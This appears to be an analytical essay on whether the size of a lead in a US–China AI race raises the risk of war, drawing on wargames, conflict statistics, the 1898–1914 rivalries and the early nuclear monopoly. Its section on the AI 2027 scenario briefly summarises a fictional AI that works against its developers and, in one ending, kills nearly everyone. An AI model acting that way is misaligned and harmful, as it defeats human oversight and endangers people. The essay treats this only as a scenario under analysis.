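Several groups have asked officials and AI experts to play out a race, because students and online volunteers don't make national decisions. One of these games, Intelligence Rising, began in 2018 as free-form role-play and later gained fixed rules. Usually four teams play governments and technology companies, and decide what to research, what to regulate and how to treat their rivals.

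According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that governments which thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The developers have grown more concerned about this over the years. They also found that companies usually ended up racing, and often neglected safety internally while stressing it to governments.

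This gives some support to the fear that a lead alarms the trailing state, because people playing that state sometimes chose to attack. But it is unclear how often they did, and the developers didn't compare games with a narrow lead to games with a wide one. The leads resulted from the players' choices, as in the online experiment.

The people who run the game also influence what happens. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. If China had then invaded, the war would have resulted partly from the moderator's view of how China responds to export controls, whether or not that view was right.

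RAND's game Breakwater is about the preventive attacks that its researchers had earlier analysed on paper. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) lists the questions behind the game, including when a competitor would use cyberattacks or military force to slow its rival down, and how beliefs about the speed and direction of AI development affect players' tolerance for risk. The size of the lead is not on the list, although players would need some idea of it to judge whether an attack was worthwhile. RAND calls its findings from the early plays "initial observations and hypotheses", which is a fair description given how few games they come from.

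Breakwater could still test the effect of a lead, but RAND would have to run the same crisis many times, telling some groups that the United States was two months ahead and others that it was two years ahead. RAND could also give the two teams in one game different estimates of the lead.

In another set of RAND exercises, *Day After AGI*, a mock National Security Advisor leads participants through an AI crisis and asks what the United States should do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in a version called Two Moonshots, participants who thought there was an advantage in being first wanted more aggressive action that would bypass the government's normal process.

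The difference here came from participants' beliefs about the value of being first. The researchers didn't assign those beliefs, so people who already favoured aggressive policies may have been more inclined to believe that the first mover wins. Still, the result fits the argument that a small lead causes haste mainly when governments think the race has a finish line.

Many expert players have read the same essays about decisive advantages and preventive war, so they may do what a frightened state would do in theory. They also know that nobody will die if they are wrong, so an official who orders a strike an hour into a game might hesitate much longer over a real one.

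### AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, the best-known story about an AI race and a detailed account of how the next few years might go. In the story, China steals an advanced model from a fictional American company called OpenBrain, and a Chinese company stays close behind. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest AI is working against them. A committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using it, knowing that the United States leads by about two months and could lose that lead if they pause.

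The story has two endings. In one, the committee carries on, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and switches to an AI that people can understand better. The government also gives OpenBrain computing power from other American companies so it can stay ahead while doing the safety work.

*AI 2027* helps readers see what an argument depends on. Its safer ending, for example, requires a government willing to pool its companies' chips, and readers can ask whether the United States would do that. The story also helps them imagine how a two-month lead would feel to committee members. But the committee's reaction is invented, so it isn't evidence of how people behave. An experiment can show that its designers were wrong, as the online race did when both main predictions failed.

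The AI Futures Project also runs a tabletop exercise in which people play the companies and governments, and the players can surprise the organisers. Some sessions have varied how competent a government is and how much it fears catastrophe. That could show whether a more worried China would seek a deal, but it doesn't test whether China would behave differently if it were further behind.

Even within the story, the size of the lead doesn't explain why only one ending is a disaster, because the committee has the same two-month lead in both when it makes its choice.

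## Statistical studies of war between equal and unequal states

Real wars offer evidence that games can't, because the leaders who started them knew that people would die. Political scientists have records of wars between states that go back to 1816, and have used these records for decades to argue about whether equal or unequal states are more likely to fight.

Supporters of balance-of-power theory think that equality deters war because a state can't count on beating a rival as strong as itself, whereas a state far stronger than its neighbours has little to stop it from bullying them. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known modern balance-of-power theorist, mainly explained why states arm and form alliances against whoever is strongest. But he also thought that the Cold War, with its two superpowers, was more stable than a world of several great powers, partly because each superpower knew whom to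 watch.

Supporters of preponderance think that unequal power keeps the peace. The weaker state doesn't dare to fight, and the stronger one can usually get what it wants without fighting. A. F. K. Organski built this idea into power-transition theory in 1958. In this theory, one dominant state shapes the international order to suit itself, and the danger comes when a challenger that dislikes this order grows nearly as strong. The historian Geoffrey Blainey also thought inequality was safer, arguing that wars begin when two states disagree about which is stronger, and that they are less likely to disagree when one is far ahead.

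Applied to AI, balance-of-power theory suggests that the rivalry would be steadier once China had caught up with the United States, while power-transition theory suggests that the period of catching up would be the most dangerous.

### Counting wars

Organski and Jacek Kugler tested power-transition theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). They compared the strongest great powers between 1860 and 1975, measured power by national income, and sorted 20 cases by whether the two states were equal and whether one was overtaking the other. There was no major war in the four unequal cases or in the six cases where the states were equal and neither was overtaking the other. There was a major war in five of the ten cases where one state was overtaking the other.

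These numbers are very small. If the risk of war had been five in 20 in every case, there would still have been a 32% chance of no war in the four unequal ones. The five cases of war also came from only a few wars, including the two world wars. Still, equal powers stayed at peace when neither was overtaking the other, which suggests that a change in the lead is more dangerous than a small lead.

Later researchers got much larger samples by including weaker states. *Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer 1992) examined all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and ranked six conditions that made war between them more likely. A shared border ranked first, followed by the absence of an alliance, of an advanced economy and of democracy. The absence of an overwhelming difference in power ranked fifth. This supports preponderance theory only for very large differences in power, and doesn't show that two equal states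 are more likely to fight than a pair in which one is moderately stronger. *Dangerous Dyads Revisited* (Buhaug 2005) repeated the analysis with newer data and other statistical methods. Most of the results were similar, but the finding about democracy depended on how Bremer had measured it.

An updated version of Bremer's analysis comes with peacesciencer, a free software package for studying war. It covers pairs of states that were neighbours or included a major power between 1816 and 2010, and it counts armed disputes that stopped short of war as well as wars. A large step towards equality (two standard deviations in the ratio of the weaker state's power to the stronger's) raises the odds of a new dispute by about 57%, which would turn a 1% chance in a given year into about 1.6%. Sharing a land border nearly triples the odds.

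Even this modest effect may have little to do with parity. Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, argues that the effect comes from the way states enter the international system. Neighbouring states often become independent at about the same time, so they begin with similar armies and economies. They may also have unsettled borders to fight over. When Gibler accounted for the conditions in which states entered the system, the link between parity and disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappeared. Gibler found no link between parity and wars.

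Gibler points out that differences in national power hardly change over time, so most of the evidence comes from comparing different pairs of states. It is weak evidence of how the same two rivals would behave if the gap between them widened, which is a serious problem for anyone applying the statistics to AI. The objection applies less to Organski and Kugler, who studied great powers overtaking each other, but they had very few cases.

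The answer can also depend on how a researcher arranges the data. Williams's *The Balance of Power and War*, in an online textbook, analyses military confrontations from 1816 to 2014 in two ways. Williams finds that stronger states started more of the confrontations, and takes this as support for balance-of-power theory. When Williams looks only at whether a pair of states had a confrontation, and not at which state started it, unequal pairs had fewer, which favours power-transition theory.

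Williams admits not knowing why the results differ, but they can both be true. Suppose each state in an equal pair starts five confrontations in a thousand years, while in an unequal pair the stronger state starts four and the weaker one starts two. The stronger state then starts more confrontations than the weaker one, but the unequal pair has six confrontations in total while the equal pair has ten.

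Williams considers the effect of relative power negligible. Williams estimates that a tenfold advantage in power raises the odds that a state starts a confrontation in a given year by about 21%, while being neighbours multiplies those odds by 23.

How a state gets its lead may matter too. Hegre's *Gravitating toward War* found that unequal pairs of states looked less prone to conflict, but that states fought more the larger and more powerful they were. A state that widens its lead by growing stronger therefore makes the pair more unequal, but also takes on the higher risk that comes with power. Holding the rival back widens the gap without adding to the leader's strength, so it looks safer on Hegre's results alone. But the rival may resent being held back, which is a drawback of American chip controls that a ratio of power can't capture.

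### Why equals can misjudge each other

If *p* is a state's chance of winning a war, a standard measure of the uncertainty about the outcome is

$$p(1-p).$$

A lead has to be large before it makes the result of a war much more predictable. Uncertainty about the result, measured as one side's chance of winning multiplied by its chance of losing, is 0.25 when the two sides are equal. It falls only to 0.24 when one side has a 60% chance of winning and to 0.21 at 70%, but it falls to 0.09 at 90%.

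Two governments can agree that a war would be a coin toss, so uncertainty doesn't automatically make them disagree. It does give them more room to. Suppose a state's chance of winning depends on its military advantage *d*, by the same kind of formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues used for technology races:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-d)}.$$

A small mistake about *d* changes the estimate of *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*) times the size of the mistake, so the same mistake shifts the estimate nearly three times as much between equals as it does when one side has a 90% chance of winning.

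Suppose both sides overestimate their own advantage by 0.5, the disputed prize is worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by going to war. If they are really equal, each believes it has a 62% chance of winning and would rather fight than accept less than 0.52 of the prize. No division can give both of them that much. If one side really has a 90% chance, it believes its chance is 94%, while the weaker side believes its own is 15%. The stronger side would settle for about 0.84 and the weaker for about 0.05, which leaves room for a deal.

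Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, models a state making an offer to another without knowing the least that the other will accept. Reed concludes from the model and from records of past disputes that this uncertainty is greatest when the two states are nearly equal in power, and that it makes conflict more likely. Moul, in *Balances of Power and European Great Power War, 1815–1939*, discusses a related theory that parity encourages war because nobody can measure power precisely.

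When two states are nearly equal, each finds it harder to predict what the other will do. A rival that turns down an offer may be bluffing or may really expect to win. Better information about both sides' strength would help, but a slightly larger lead would do little. In AI that information is poor, since even specialists' estimates of what a single model can do can differ severalfold.

But uncertainty can also restrain a government that dislikes gambling. Suppose its leaders subtract the full *p*(1 − *p*) from the value they place on going to war. They then subtract 0.25 for a war against an equal, but only 0.09 for a war they have a 90% chance of winning. So the same formula can support either side of the old dispute, depending on whether leaders are overconfident or cautious.

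### When leaders expect the balance to change

Most of these studies measure states' current power, but the commitment problem depends on the power that leaders expect states to have later. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power. They found that the higher a state's expected future chance of winning, the more likely another state was to start a war against it. These forecasts may differ from what leaders believed at the time.

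Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, asked whether an expected shift is more dangerous between equals or unequals. Schub starts from a model in which the declining state attacks if

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c(1-\delta)^2.$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, *c* is the declining state's cost of war, and *δ* is how much the declining state values the next period compared with this one. When *δ* is close to 1, the left-hand side is roughly the size of the shift. The current balance doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so a dominant state and one equal to its rival would react similarly to the same shift.

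Schub then assumes that war costs less against a weak enemy than against a strong one, and that cautious leaders avoid wars whose outcome is uncertain. Both changes make a dominant state quicker to attack. A state facing a near-equal tolerates a larger shift in power before it fights, because the war would be costly and it might well lose.

Schub's poster, an earlier version of the work, tests this on 113 cases of rivals with nuclear programmes and 16 shifts in power between major states. Egypt, facing Iraq between 1976 and 2002, had 44% of the pair's combined military strength, measured by spending. The United States, facing Iraq between 1987 and 2000, had 98%. An increase from 44% to 98% raises the estimated chance of preventive conflict by 21 percentage points, from a baseline of 16%.

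Schub considers this good news for the United States and China, because only a very large shift should lead near-equals to fight. That may be too optimistic, because most of the cases involve nuclear programmes, and a strong state can bomb a weak rival's reactor without much fear of retaliation, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981. An attack on China would carry a much greater risk of retaliation. Schub also warns that the shifts did not happen at random, which could distort the result if unequal rivals are more or less likely than near-equals to experience one.

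Bremer found war less likely when one state was much stronger than the other, and Schub found it more likely. But Bremer looked at all pairs of states, most of which had no reason to expect a sudden shift in power, while Schub looked only at pairs in which such a shift was coming. A wide lead could therefore be peaceful until the leader expects to lose it, which is also when Burdette and Demelash's AGI monopolist would be tempted to attack.

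Schub and Organski also disagree about when the danger of war is greatest. Organski argues that it peaks as the challenger draws level, while Schub argues that a declining state has most reason to attack earlier, when it is still far ahead.

### National power and a lead in AI

These studies usually measure power with the Composite Indicator of National Capability (CINC), which combines a state's share of the world's military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, energy use, total population and urban population. The underlying data are patchy. At least one value is missing or zero in 61% of the yearly entries, and 56% show no iron or steel production.

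CINC also gives odd results for modern states. By 2007 it ranked China above the United States, mainly because China had more people and made more steel. By this measure, the feared power transition happened years before the AI race began.

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the ratio of two states' CINC scores was barely better than random guessing at predicting who would win a dispute. They used machine learning to build a better measure from the same data, then used it to repeat an earlier study of power and conflict. The earlier study's conclusions no longer held, and conflict was now always most likely when the stronger state was the one that benefited least from the existing arrangements. Switching measures of power changed the result in this case, although Williams thinks it seldom makes a great difference.

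Carroll and Kenkel's result suggests that a wide lead would be most dangerous if held by a state that felt it was getting too little, which is close to Organski's view of dissatisfied challengers. Neither theory covers how fast a lead in AI would have to turn into other kinds of power for this to matter.

Large totals don't decide individual wars either. *Deficiency of Disparity*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, examines the Russo-Japanese War and the wars in Afghanistan and Ukraine, and stresses military doctrine, readiness and the ability to send forces where they are needed. AI could improve some of these long before it affected steel production or population. CINC has no measure of technology, so it would not show a six-month lead in AI.

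Nuclear weapons make the older record harder to use. The major wars that Organski and Kugler counted all took place before any two rivals both had nuclear weapons, and no two nuclear-armed great powers have fought a major war since. Equal power, nuclear deterrence or luck could explain the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union.

These studies are also hard to apply to AI because national power usually shifts over decades and researchers measure it once a year, whereas a Chinese model can fall from third place to ninth in two months. The records count only wars and armed disputes, so they would omit a government's decision to cancel a safety test because its rival was close behind.

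## Germany's rivalries with Britain and Russia, 1898–1914

Before the First World War, Germany was behind Britain at sea and ahead of Russia on land. It was trying to catch up with the British navy, the strongest in the world. Its army was the best in Europe, but its generals expected Russia to become too strong for them by about 1917. The naval race caused a panic and a great deal of spending, but neither side attacked the other to win it. Germany went to war with Russia, and many historians think that fear of Russia's growth was one of the reasons. The letters, diaries and telegrams of the people who made the decisions help explain this difference, which a yearly index of national power can't.

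### How a new ship shrank Britain's lead

Germany's navy laws of 1898 and 1900 began its naval rivalry with Britain. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, wanted two large warships for every three British ones, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). That ratio would give Germany a real chance in a defensive battle in the North Sea, and he thought the threat would make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power.

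The German fleet would be vulnerable for years while it grew, a period Tirpitz called the "danger zone". In 1904 and again in 1908 Admiral John Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain destroy the German fleet in harbour without warning. The government never adopted the idea, but rumours of such an attack spread in early 1907, and some parents in the naval port of Kiel kept their children home from school. Britain's wide lead made a surprise attack attractive to Fisher and alarmed Germany, but it did not cause a war.

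In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which was faster than older battleships and had ten 12-inch guns, while most of them had four. Britain had far more of the older ships than Germany, and they were still useful, but both navies soon measured their strength in dreadnoughts. According to the History Learning Site, Britain had launched eight dreadnought battleships by the end of 1909 and Germany seven. Britain also had a few more battle cruisers than Germany, which had similar guns but thinner armour and greater speed.

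Britain had therefore erased much of its lead. It might have lost that lead anyway, because the United States and Japan were already designing similar ships. Building the first such ship at least gave Britain a head start.

### The naval scare of 1909

Between 1905 and 1908, British naval attachés toured German shipyards and reported that the yards could build far more warships than they were building. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* traces these reports through the archives. One attaché calculated in 1906 that six yards could each finish a battleship within two years. Guns and their mountings took longer to make than hulls, so the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, also watched the arms manufacturer Krupp and learned it was building huge new workshops. In July 1908 the head of naval intelligence, Edmond Slade, concluded that Germany would soon be able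 to start eight or nine battleships a year, compared with the maximum of six that the Admiralty had just estimated for Britain.

This didn't cause much alarm while Germany kept to its published building timetable. But in October 1908 a Berlin newspaper reported that the naval office had already assigned two battleships that it was not supposed to order until the following April. The British attaché confirmed the story and heard that the shipyards were collecting materials.

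The Admiralty wanted a second source and turned to Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for the arms company Vickers. When a shipyard in Danzig refused to let him in, he walked across the ice in front of it and saw a large battleship on the slip, weeks before its contract was due. Dawson also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, an ingredient of armour and heavy guns, for the second half of 1909. The main British arms companies together used about that much in a year.

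The Admiralty had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers by spring 1912, compared with Britain's 18. It now forecast 17 for Germany and thought 21 possible if Germany ordered ships early again the next year.

In January 1909 the admirals on the navy's governing board signed a statement that Germany really was speeding up its shipbuilding, and made it known that they would resign if the government ignored them. Reginald McKenna, the minister for the navy, had taken office as an opponent of high military spending, but he too threatened to resign. The Admiralty demanded six ships, by Winston Churchill's later account, while he and David Lloyd George, who led the cabinet's opposition to the increase, thought four were enough. The public took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". Parliament authorised eight, although according to Weapons and Warfare, Britain would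 have cancelled four of them if Germany had agreed to negotiate an end to the race.

Germany had ten such ships in the spring of 1912. It didn't reach 21 until after the war had begun.

The reports of early orders were correct. Tirpitz admitted in March 1909 that he had promised two contracts ahead of time, but said he did this to get a better price and still expected delivery three years after the official date. British officials didn't believe him. Slade thought Germany could complete its ships in little more than two years, when its yards took between 36 and 40 months. Starting early could gain a few months, but Slade underestimated the building time by about a year. This is why Germany ended up with three fewer ships than the Admiralty had forecast even before it heard about the early orders.

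Visitors to Germany could easily see the new workshops, but not that the navy kept changing its designs or that the companies supplying almost all its armour often delivered late. Qian sees a similar mistake in American worries about China's electricity supply.

Some historians suspect that the Admiralty exaggerated the threat to get money. Seligmann argues convincingly that the Admiralty believed its own warnings, because officials made the same claims in private letters, and the navy still stated in internal papers in 1913 that Germany had placed the orders early.

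Ministers argued for months and considered several options for how many ships to build, so the scare was not a clear example of a rushed decision. Their fear of parity made them spend too much, and the taxes to pay for the ships contributed to a constitutional crisis. But Britain didn't gamble on a war, and the mistake left it safer at sea than it had meant to be.

### Britain pulls ahead

Britain soon restored its lead. In 1908–09 it had 12 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers built or under construction to Germany's ten, a lead of 20%. When war began in 1914, it had 45 to Germany's 26, a lead of 73%. Germany found it hard to raise taxes for more ships, while the British government had shown that it would pay whatever was necessary.

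The wider lead didn't produce an arms agreement. In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin to seek one. Britain wanted Germany to build fewer ships, and Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war. 1914-1918-online concludes that such talks never had a chance, because neither side would accept an agreement to its disadvantage. This example doesn't support Anthropic's hope that China will negotiate more readily from far behind. A trailing state may see no reason to sign a treaty that makes its inferiority permanent.

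The two navies reached something close to an understanding without a treaty. In 1912 Churchill, then navy minister, announced that Britain would keep 60% more dreadnoughts than Germany, and in 1913 Tirpitz said he could accept that ratio. Britain and Germany worked together to contain wars in the Balkans, and British warships were visiting Kiel as guests when the crisis of 1914 began. The naval rivalry had become calmer and more predictable, though much distrust remained.

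Germany turned back to its army, passing laws in 1912 and 1913 that added well over 100,000 soldiers. Losing the naval race was one reason, since critics of Tirpitz could now argue that the money would do more good on land. But Germany would probably have enlarged its army anyway, because the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913 strengthened Serbia and weakened the position of Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. France responded by keeping conscripts for three years instead of two, and Russia planned a much larger army. Britain's lead at sea helped push German money and attention towards the competition on land, but didn't create that competition.

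In December 1912, the German army and navy disagreed at a meeting with Kaiser Wilhelm II about when to go to war. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the army's general staff, wanted war "the sooner the better". Tirpitz said the navy would prefer to wait a year and a half, according to the diary of a third participant, which The Local quotes. The army expected its position to get worse, while the navy expected to be better prepared after a delay. Both men served the same emperor and faced the same enemies, so their disagreement is unusually good evidence that people's patience depends on whether a lead is growing or shrinking.

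### Russia's Great Programme

Russia already had more soldiers than Germany, but Germany led in training, heavy artillery and, above all, speed of mobilisation. Germany could call up its reservists and move them to the front by train in about two weeks. Russia was much larger and had fewer railways, so German planners expected it to need about six weeks. They planned to use that time to defeat France, Russia's ally, and then send their troops east.

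Russia's Great Programme, which became law in 1914, was to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40% and give it more artillery by 1917. Russia was also using French loans to build railways towards the German border. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could fully mobilise, so each day Russia cut from its mobilisation would leave Germany a day less to do so. If Russia could mobilise fast enough, the plan would stop working, and the German general staff had no other plan for a war on two fronts.

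In the spring of 1914, Moltke told the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, that there was no alternative to a preventive war while Germany "could still more or less pass the test", as Mental Floss quotes him. Jagow refused to work for one. But in July he wrote to the German ambassador in London that Russia would be ready in a few years and would then crush Germany by the number of its soldiers. He said he didn't want a preventive war, but that Germany should not shrink from a fight if one came.

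Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor, was just as gloomy. The diary of his assistant, Kurt Riezler, records him saying in early July that the future belonged to Russia, though some historians suspect that Riezler later rewrote this part. According to *The illusion of limited war* (Jarausch, 2012), Bethmann Hollweg admitted during the war that it had been a preventive war "in a certain sense". The generals had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two years' time.

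This is an example of the commitment problem, because Russia couldn't credibly promise not to use its new army. The generals preferred war in 1914 to war in 1917 because they thought a poor chance of winning was better than none. Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austrian chief of staff, thought his country would have had an easy war in 1908 and a fair chance in 1912. He still wanted to fight in 1914, though by then he called it a sheer gamble.

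### The July crisis by the clock

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austrian throne. Austria-Hungary wanted to punish Serbia and asked for German support in case Russia intervened. The Kaiser promised it on 5 July, after lunch with the Austrian ambassador, and Bethmann Hollweg confirmed the promise the next day, while Moltke was away at a spa. Germany made its most important decision of the crisis this quickly even though it faced no deadline.

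The Austrians then took more than two weeks to deliver their demands. After that, governments gave one another less and less time.

| Date | Ultimatum from | To | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary | Serbia | 48 hours |
| 31 July | Germany | France | 18 hours |
| 31 July | Germany | Russia | 12 hours |
| 2 August | Germany | Belgium | 12 hours |
| 4 August | Britain | Germany | about 5 hours |

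Serbia accepted most of the demands. When the Kaiser read its answer on 28 July, he thought there was no longer any reason for war, and suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade, the Serbian capital, and then negotiate. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia that day, and Bethmann Hollweg passed the Kaiser's idea to Vienna late and in a weaker form.

Russia's leaders wanted to put pressure on Austria-Hungary without threatening Germany, so they considered mobilising only part of the army. Their generals objected that they had no plan for this and that improvising one would ruin a full mobilisation later. Tsar Nicholas II ordered full mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that night after a telegram from the Kaiser, and ordered it again the next afternoon under pressure from his ministers and generals. The foreign minister then told the chief of staff to smash his telephone, so that the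 tsar couldn't call to cancel the order again.

Because Russia mobilised slowly, it wanted to start early. Germany had to defeat France before Russia was ready, so it couldn't let Russia mobilise without doing the same. The German plan also required troops to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège within days, which left almost no time between mobilising and fighting. In *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, a memorandum to the chancellor dated 29 July, Moltke (1914) warned that Germany's position was getting worse every day while its enemies prepared. He predicted in the same memorandum that a general war would ruin European civilisation for decades, but he still pressed for mobilisation.

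On 1 August the Kaiser thought for a few hours that Britain might keep France out of the war, and told Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that this was impossible, because an army of a million men couldn't be improvised. The general staff had stopped updating its plan for an eastern campaign in 1913. Germany's only current plan for fighting Russia therefore began with an attack on Belgium and France.

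These decisions were rushed in the sense that the governments left options unexamined because they thought delay was dangerous. But staff officers had already removed many of those options in peacetime. Germany could mobilise a few weeks faster than Russia, and a plan that relies on such a lead works only if the army acts at once.

### Stress, time and the sense of having no choice

Ole Holsti, a political scientist then at Stanford University, tried to measure how the pressure affected leaders. *The 1914 Case* (Holsti, 1965) used messages that leaders of Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia wrote during the crisis and that their governments later published. Coders marked each place where a leader treated time as a factor in a decision, and whether leaders described a government as having a choice or as being forced to act. The reliability of the coding was 0.87, where 1 would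 mean perfect agreement between coders.

Holsti divided the crisis into 12 periods with about the same volume of documents, so the periods were long in early July and short at the end. He ranked them by how often leaders mentioned time pressure, adjusted for the amount of text, and found that the periods from 29 July to 4 August ranked higher than the earlier ones. Leaders also tended to think that they had no options left but that their enemies could still stop. On 31 July, for example, as Germany was sending Russia an ultimatum, the Kaiser told Nicholas II that the tsar could still prevent a catastrophe.

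Leaders might write such things to shift the blame, so Holsti checked the most private papers, including the Kaiser's notes in the margins of telegrams, and found much the same pattern.

It is harder to tell whether stress caused the pattern. Leaders had less time in the last week, so they would have mentioned it more often even if they had been calm. The test also covers only 12 periods from one crisis, which researchers chose because it ended in war. Holsti himself cites a 1941 article by the sociologist Theodore Abel, who found that governments usually decide on war calmly and long before the fighting starts.

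Holsti observed that in the final week before war in 1914, leaders increasingly believed that their enemies could cripple them with a sudden blow and meant to, although no state could do so. The real deadlines explain this belief less well than they explain his other observations. The Kaiser feared that five flotillas of Russian torpedo boats could close the straits into the Baltic within 16 hours, although the Russian Baltic fleet was no match for the German navy. Winter (2003), in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, found a related distortion in how British and German newspapers and diplomatic papers reported statements. They exaggerated the desire for power in the other side's statements and played it down in their own side's.

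Psychologists have found that moderate stress can improve people's performance and severe stress can damage it. George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, lists poorer attention and more rigid, short-term thinking among the effects of severe stress. He also warns that most of the experiments used students doing simple tasks. Leaders in 1914 behaved as this research would predict, but their rigid war plans would have led even unstressed leaders to behave in some of the same ways.

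### Whether German leaders wanted the war

The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders were mainly responsible for the war, and later that they had been preparing for it since the meeting of December 1912. The American political scientist Dale Copeland goes further in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), arguing that German leaders deliberately brought about a great war because they were at the height of their military power and expected Russia to overtake them. Lambi likewise writes that the army saw 1914 as its opportunity for the preventive war it had advocated since 1912.

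In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark argues that Europe's governments shared responsibility for the war because their leaders all took risks without understanding how their decisions would combine. *July 1914 revisited and revised* (Williamson, 2014) also describes a move away from explanations centred on Germany. Jarausch takes a position between the two views, arguing that Bethmann Hollweg gambled on Austria-Hungary defeating Serbia quickly. If Russia backed down, its alliance with France and Britain might break up, and if it didn't, Germany would have a continental war that its generals thought it could still win.

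Copeland's account has trouble explaining why Germany went to war in 1914 and not earlier. Russia was weakest in 1905, when it lost a war to Japan and faced a revolution, but Germany didn't attack. Copeland can reply that Germany had little reason to hurry until Russia's recovery was in sight. But German generals were already worried about Russia in 1912 and 1913, and crises in those years passed without a great war.

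Levy and Mulligan (2021) argue in *Why 1914 but Not Before* that slow changes can't explain why one crisis led to war when earlier ones did not. They point to the shifting balance of power in the Balkans and to the assassination itself, which removed Franz Ferdinand, the most effective opponent of war in Vienna. Their explanation fits the evidence better than the claim that Germany had planned a war for a fixed date. German leaders feared how strong Russia would be by 1917, which made them willing to risk war when an opportunity came, but they didn't create the opportunity.

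Moltke's memorandum also makes it hard to fully accept Clark's picture of leaders who failed to see the danger. Herwig argues in *Military Doomsday Machine* that small groups of leaders chose war deliberately and were not dragged into it by their military machinery. The timetables mattered most in the last few days of the crisis. As Levy found in an earlier study, leaders had some room for manoeuvre at the start and less as it went on.

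### The two rivalries compared

| | At sea: Britain ahead of Germany | On land: Germany ahead of Russia |
|---|---|---|
| How large was the lead? | 20% in dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in 1908–09, 73% in 1914 | A few weeks in mobilisation, plus better training and heavy artillery |
| How large did each side believe it was? | The British feared losing it by 1912; German navy leaders were slow to admit that they had lost the race | German generals thought they could still win in 1914 but probably not in 1917; Russian leaders knew their army wasn't ready |
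| Which way was it moving? | Shrinking until about 1909, then growing | Shrinking |
| What did each side do, and how fast? | Britain ordered eight ships after months of debate; Germany kept building, then gave priority to its army | Germany backed Austria-Hungary within two days; Russia ordered full mobilisation on 30 July, and Germany declared war two days later |

The shift in power on land was more dangerous than the one between Britain and Germany. Power-transition theory would predict the opposite, because Britain was the dominant state and Germany its dissatisfied challenger. The two did go to war, but mainly because Germany invaded Belgium and France.

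Britain feared losing its naval lead over Germany, and Germany feared losing its lead on land over Russia. Britain could keep its lead peacefully by building more ships, because it was richer than Germany and didn't need a large army. Germany couldn't keep its lead by expanding its army, because Russia had more than twice as many people and the German parliament disliked new taxes. Diplomacy might have kept Germany safe, but its leaders had little faith in it by 1914.

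The German generals may also have been wrong about how fast their lead was disappearing. Russian troops invaded East Prussia in mid-August 1914, much earlier than the Germans had planned for, but they fought much worse than the generals had feared. Within two weeks, a smaller German army had destroyed one of the two invading armies at Tannenberg.

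## The American nuclear monopoly and its end, 1945–1950

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for 49 months, from its first test in 1945 to the first Soviet test in 1949. That lead was about twice the longest that Anthropic hopes for in AI. During it, the United States neither attacked the Soviet Union nor built bombs as fast as it could. The Soviet Union hurried to catch up, and succeeded almost four years earlier than American intelligence had thought likely. Four months after learning of the Soviet test, President Harry Truman decided to develop the hydrogen bomb.

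### A monopoly with few bombs

Official Department of Energy figures show that the American stockpile was tiny at first. The Soviet figures in the table come from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, which uses an older series with higher figures for the United States. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) quotes the forecasts.

| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs | American forecast of the first Soviet bomb |
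|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 | – |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | The same, until the test on 29 August |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | – |

The monopoly did not give the United States a decisive advantage. In May 1949, a study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union (Holloway, *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*). The war plan that followed assumed that the Soviet army would overrun Western Europe and that the Allies would have to fight their way back, as they had in 1944.

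Very few people in Washington knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser in the 1960s, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that even George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, never knew.

### Why the forecasts were wrong

American analysts relied too heavily on their estimate of Soviet uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up the rich ore in other countries and restricted exports of ore-processing equipment. Prewar surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore of its own, so the analysts thought a shortage would delay the Soviet bomb for years.

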